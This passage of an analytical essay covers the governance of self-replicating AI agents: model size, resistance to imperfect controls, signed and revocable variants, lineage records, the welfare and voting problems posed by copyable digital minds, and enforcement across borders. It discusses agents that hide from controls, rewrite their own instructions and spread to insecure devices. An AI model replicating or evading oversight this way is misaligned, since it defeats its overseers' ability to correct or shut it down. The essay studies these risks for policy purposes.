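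An agent that carried its own model would be much larger than a worm. Slammer was only 376 bytes long, whereas a model with 30 billion parameters, at one byte each, takes up 30 gigabytes and would need 40 minutes to cross a connection of 100 megabits a second. The agent would also need a machine with enough memory, and its heavy processor use might alert the owner. Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) reports similar doubts from sceptics, who think models are too large to move efficiently and would struggle to find enough computing power. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* says Anthropic reported in October 2026 that models with under 30 billion parameters could do many of the steps needed to spread among poorly secured household devices but struggled with the whole sequence, which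 GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed in simplified tests.

### Whether imperfect controls breed resistance

Müller and colleagues expect any control on evolving AI to select for ways around it unless the control is 100% effective. In a passage that Boudry quotes, they argue that an imperfect control on an evolving organism is "bound to undermine its own efficiency", because it gives the greatest advantage to whatever can get around it. Widespread use of antibiotics has produced resistant bacteria in this way.

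The argument is right about which variant gains. The table compares the number of successors that an ordinary agent would leave with the number for a resistant agent, which hides better but spends some of its effort on hiding.

| Control | Ordinary agent | Resistant agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Weak | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Strong | 0.5 | 0.9 |

Without control, the resistant agent's share of the population shrinks. Under weak control, it is the only kind that grows, as Müller and colleagues predict, though it grows more slowly than it would with no control. Under strong control, both kinds die out. An imperfect control can therefore work if it keeps every variant, including those that haven't appeared yet, to an average of fewer than one successor per agent.

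Good control also leaves fewer chances for resistance to arise. In the population that settles at 50, existing copies make 40 new ones each period. If one new copy in 10,000 happens to be resistant, the first will take 250 periods to appear, on average. With an *R* of 0.95, the population settles at 200 and makes 190 new copies a period, which shortens the average wait to about 53 periods. Bacteria have far more chances to become resistant because a single infection can contain billions of them.

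Agents that deliberately rewrote their own instructions could get around a control much sooner than agents that relied on lucky changes. Malware gives some idea of how defenders cope with deliberate change, because people revise it when defenders detect it. Boudry notes that some viruses are even designed to alter their own code, but that defenders update their protection long before every computer is infected.

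This record is good evidence that imperfect controls are worth having. A software company can release a fix in days, whereas a new antibiotic takes years to develop. The record is weaker evidence about agents that could work out new tricks for themselves, since a worm gets new tricks only when its author adds them. It also offers little reassurance about cheap devices that never receive updates, to which Conficker's history is most relevant.

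### Central control and measurable thresholds

Müller and colleagues want the reproduction of AI systems to stay under centralised human control. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research says this control "needs to be absolute and complete". *Robot Evolution* contains an older proposal for robots that shows what this might involve. Under that proposal, robots would reproduce only in one or a few centres, where people would count them, limit daily production, test new robots before release, and shut everything down if necessary.

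Approving each variant of an agent would be more practical than approving each new instance, which would be slow and mostly pointless because instances of the same variant are alike. Central approval of every copy makes more sense for robots, which need factories anyway. A regulator or developer could attach a digital signature to every approved variant, and data centres would refuse to run anything unsigned. If a variant later proved dangerous, the regulator could cancel its signature. People who owned their own chips could still ignore the system.

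Rana and Singh propose conditions for releasing powerful agents, including that variants be signed and revocable. They also want developers to prevent agents from acquiring cloud servers or deploying themselves without supervision, run agents in sealed environments, have an independent party log risky actions, and plan shutdown tests. Developers would keep lineage records of prompts, stored memories, tools, model changes and settings. If a harmful variant and each of its descendants produced three more, there would be 363 descendants after five generations, and without records nobody could be sure of finding them all.

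These conditions are described as thresholds, but most are simple prohibitions and need clearer definitions. The bug-fixing firm's scheduling rule probably doesn't count as self-deployment, because the agent plays no part in the decision. If the firm told the agent to keep up with the bug reports and the agent started the same instances itself, that probably would count. A numerical limit might be easier to enforce. For example, the firm could cap the number of instances and prevent the agent from changing the cap.

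Rana and Singh argue that existing rules focus mainly on intended use, capability, transparency, human oversight, cybersecurity and monitoring after release. They cite the European Union's AI Act and the risk framework of the American standards agency NIST, and say such rules don't identify the point at which a single system becomes an evolving population. The AI Act does list models that make copies of themselves among the possible risks of general-purpose AI, in Recital 110 of its preamble. But a recital helps courts interpret the law and doesn't forbid anything by itself. Company commitments have also treated the subject tentatively. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework listed autonomous replication as an area for research, separately from the capabilities for which the company had set thresholds.

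Müller and colleagues, in their reply to Boudry, justify acting now by quoting the 1992 Rio Declaration, which says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against serious or irreversible damage. This is a good argument for logs, lineage records and identity checks, which cost little compared with running the agents. Absolute control of all copying is harder to justify this way because it would be expensive and might prevent a lot of useful work.

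### Equal incomes and equal votes

These rules treat agents as property or hazards. If agents had moral or legal standing, limiting their reproduction would be much harder to justify, but Shulman and Bostrom argue that some limit would still be necessary. They point out that most people accept equal welfare payments, equal votes and the freedom to have children. A society probably could not keep all three if some members could copy themselves freely.

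A country of 10 million people that spends $200 billion a year on a guaranteed income can pay each person $20,000. Suppose it grants the same income to 1,000 digital minds that each cost 20 cents an hour to run, or $1,752 a year. Each payment would cover a mind's running cost more than eleven times over, so every mind could afford to have copies. If the budget stayed fixed and the minds had no other income, their number could grow until the payment fell to $1,752. There would then be 104 million minds, a number they would reach in about 17 months if they doubled every month. People would also receive $1,752 a year, which isn't enough to live on in a rich country.

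Raising taxes wouldn't help for long. If the government doubled the budget to $400 billion, the payment would rise to about $3,500, and copying would resume until the payment fell back to $1,752. Paying according to need wouldn't solve the problem either. The money that supports one person for a year would support eleven digital minds, and Shulman and Bostrom note that giving money where it does the most good would send nearly all of it to the minds that are cheapest to run.

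Votes are even cheaper to multiply, because a copy needs to exist only on election day. If all 10 million people voted, a single digital mind could outvote them with slightly more than 10 million copies. Running them for one hour at 20 cents each would cost about $2 million, if enough chips were available. If each copy had to exist for a year before voting, the cost would rise to $17.5 billion, which would deter most candidates but perhaps not a large company.

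Shulman and Bostrom suggest that anyone who copies themselves might have to share their voting power with the copies. A mind and its 10 million copies would then have one vote in total. This works well for a single election but less well over decades, because a copy made 30 years ago may have its own work, friends and opinions, yet would still have only a tiny fraction of a vote. The government could let copies earn a full vote gradually, but then a group of copies that waited long enough could eventually win a majority, unless the law also limited how many copies it could make.

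### A fund for every copy or a cap on numbers

Shulman and Bostrom suggest that prospective parents should post a bond large enough to meet the needs of their offspring. For a mind that costs $1,752 a year to run, a fund of $35,040 earning 5% a year would cover the cost indefinitely. A parent that saved $1 an hour would need four years to provide it, compared with two months to save a first month's rent in the earlier example.

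Requiring people to endow each copy they make protects copies from poverty and taxpayers from having to support them, but it doesn't limit how many copies the rich can make. Someone with $35 billion could endow a million at once. The fund can also be too small. If competition for chips doubled their rent, the fund would cover only half the running cost, and the copy would have to earn the rest.

Their other suggestion is reproductive permits with a quota. In the market described earlier, where perfect competition led to 9,000 instances, permits for only 6,000 would work much like a shortage of chips, except that the government would decide who gained. Each permit would be worth $3 an hour, so the government could collect $18,000 an hour by auctioning them. If it gave them away, the recipients would get that money.

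| Rule | What it achieves | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A fund for each copy | Copies can pay their way from the start | The rich can still make as many as they like |
| A cap on numbers | Total claims on incomes and votes stay predictable | Somebody has to decide who may reproduce |
| Shared voting power | Copying brings no extra votes | Copies that have become different people have almost no vote |

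Limits on copying would seem oppressive if a government imposed them on human parents. Shulman and Bostrom compare digital minds to people who can pour garden debris into a machine and have a baby every few minutes. Societies would probably restrict how often people could do this, because a few enthusiasts could bankrupt the welfare system. If that restriction would be acceptable for people who could reproduce that quickly, it may also be acceptable for digital minds that can.

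People can object to free copying without being prejudiced against machines. A fair law would apply to anyone who could reproduce as fast as digital agents, whatever they were made of. But people's willingness to impose a limit doesn't prove that the limit would be just, or settle where it should be. A quota could allow each mind two copies in its lifetime, or none. If someone makes a copy illegally and the copy has moral standing, deleting it would punish it for what its maker did, so the penalty would have to fall on the maker.

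Shulman and Bostrom hope that people and digital minds can both do very well. They consider giving people only 0.01% of all resources and digital minds the rest. If digital minds made the economy a million times larger, that 0.01% would be a hundred times today's entire output. Such a bargain would be hard to keep when people are a tiny minority. They suggest creating a large majority of digital minds that want to uphold it, but acknowledge that designing minds to agree with an arrangement may be objectionable.

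Such a majority would also need protection from being outnumbered by minds that copy themselves faster. If 60% of minds supported the bargain and their number grew 9% a year, while the number of other minds grew 10%, the supporters would lose their majority after about 44 years. A quota that limited every lineage to the same growth rate would keep the shares constant.

### When the limit stops at a border

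An operator can move an agent to another country by sending a file. In the same market, where an instance costs $1 an hour to run, an additional fee of $1 an hour would leave 8,000 instances if no operator could move abroad. If operators could run their agents abroad for $1.20 an hour, they would all move, leaving 8,800 instances worldwide and no revenue for the country that charged the fee.

The country could avoid much of this by charging the fee on agent work sold to its residents, wherever the agents run. Operators would then gain nothing on those sales by moving. But the government would have to find out how many agents had worked on each service, and foreign firms would have an incentive to underreport the number. A cap on the number of agents would be even harder to enforce this way, because the same agent can serve several countries.

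Weak enforcement against unauthorised copies in one country creates problems for others. If a country holds *R* at 0.8 but 1,000 copies arrive each period from a neighbour that doesn't remove them, the number of copies in the country settles at 5,000, however well it guards its own weights. It can lower that number by removing copies faster, but helping the neighbour remove them might be cheaper.

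*Scientific slop*, a paper about AI in genomics, argues that societies have restrained a technology only where substitutes existed, where competitors gained little by defying the restriction, or where regulators could control a single chokepoint. Other restrictions have been partial, temporary, or limited to certain countries. For example, the containment rules that biologists adopted at the 1975 Asilomar conference loosened within a decade as competition grew. The paper concludes that AI meets none of the three conditions.

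People could limit the copying of large models more easily than that conclusion suggests. The paper's concern is that AI output spreads as soon as somebody publishes it, but an agent also needs chips and power to keep running. Only a few companies make the most important components, and inspectors can easily find a large data centre. At 01.me's estimate of 650 watts per agent, a 1.1-gigawatt site could run about 1.7 million agents, while a hidden 1-megawatt building could run only about 1,500. An agreement could therefore limit the largest populations without finding every small one, although smaller models would let more agents run on the same power.

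Governments would first have to agree on what to count. A limit on instances running at once is easier to check than a limit on copies ever made, because an operator may start and delete thousands of copies a day. Inspectors would need access to data centres and their records, and countries would need a penalty for cheating, such as cutting off the supply of new chips. The agreement would also have to cover the publication of weights, because weights published legally in one country are soon available in the others.

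Countries would probably agree more easily on limiting unauthorised copies than on limiting profitable ones. A government that limits its firms' agents loses income to rivals that don't, the same dilemma competing firms face. It loses very little by removing agents that have no operator and use other people's computers, so cooperation would mainly require cloud companies and police forces in different countries to share information quickly. However, a government that wants such agents as weapons would have a reason to shelter them.
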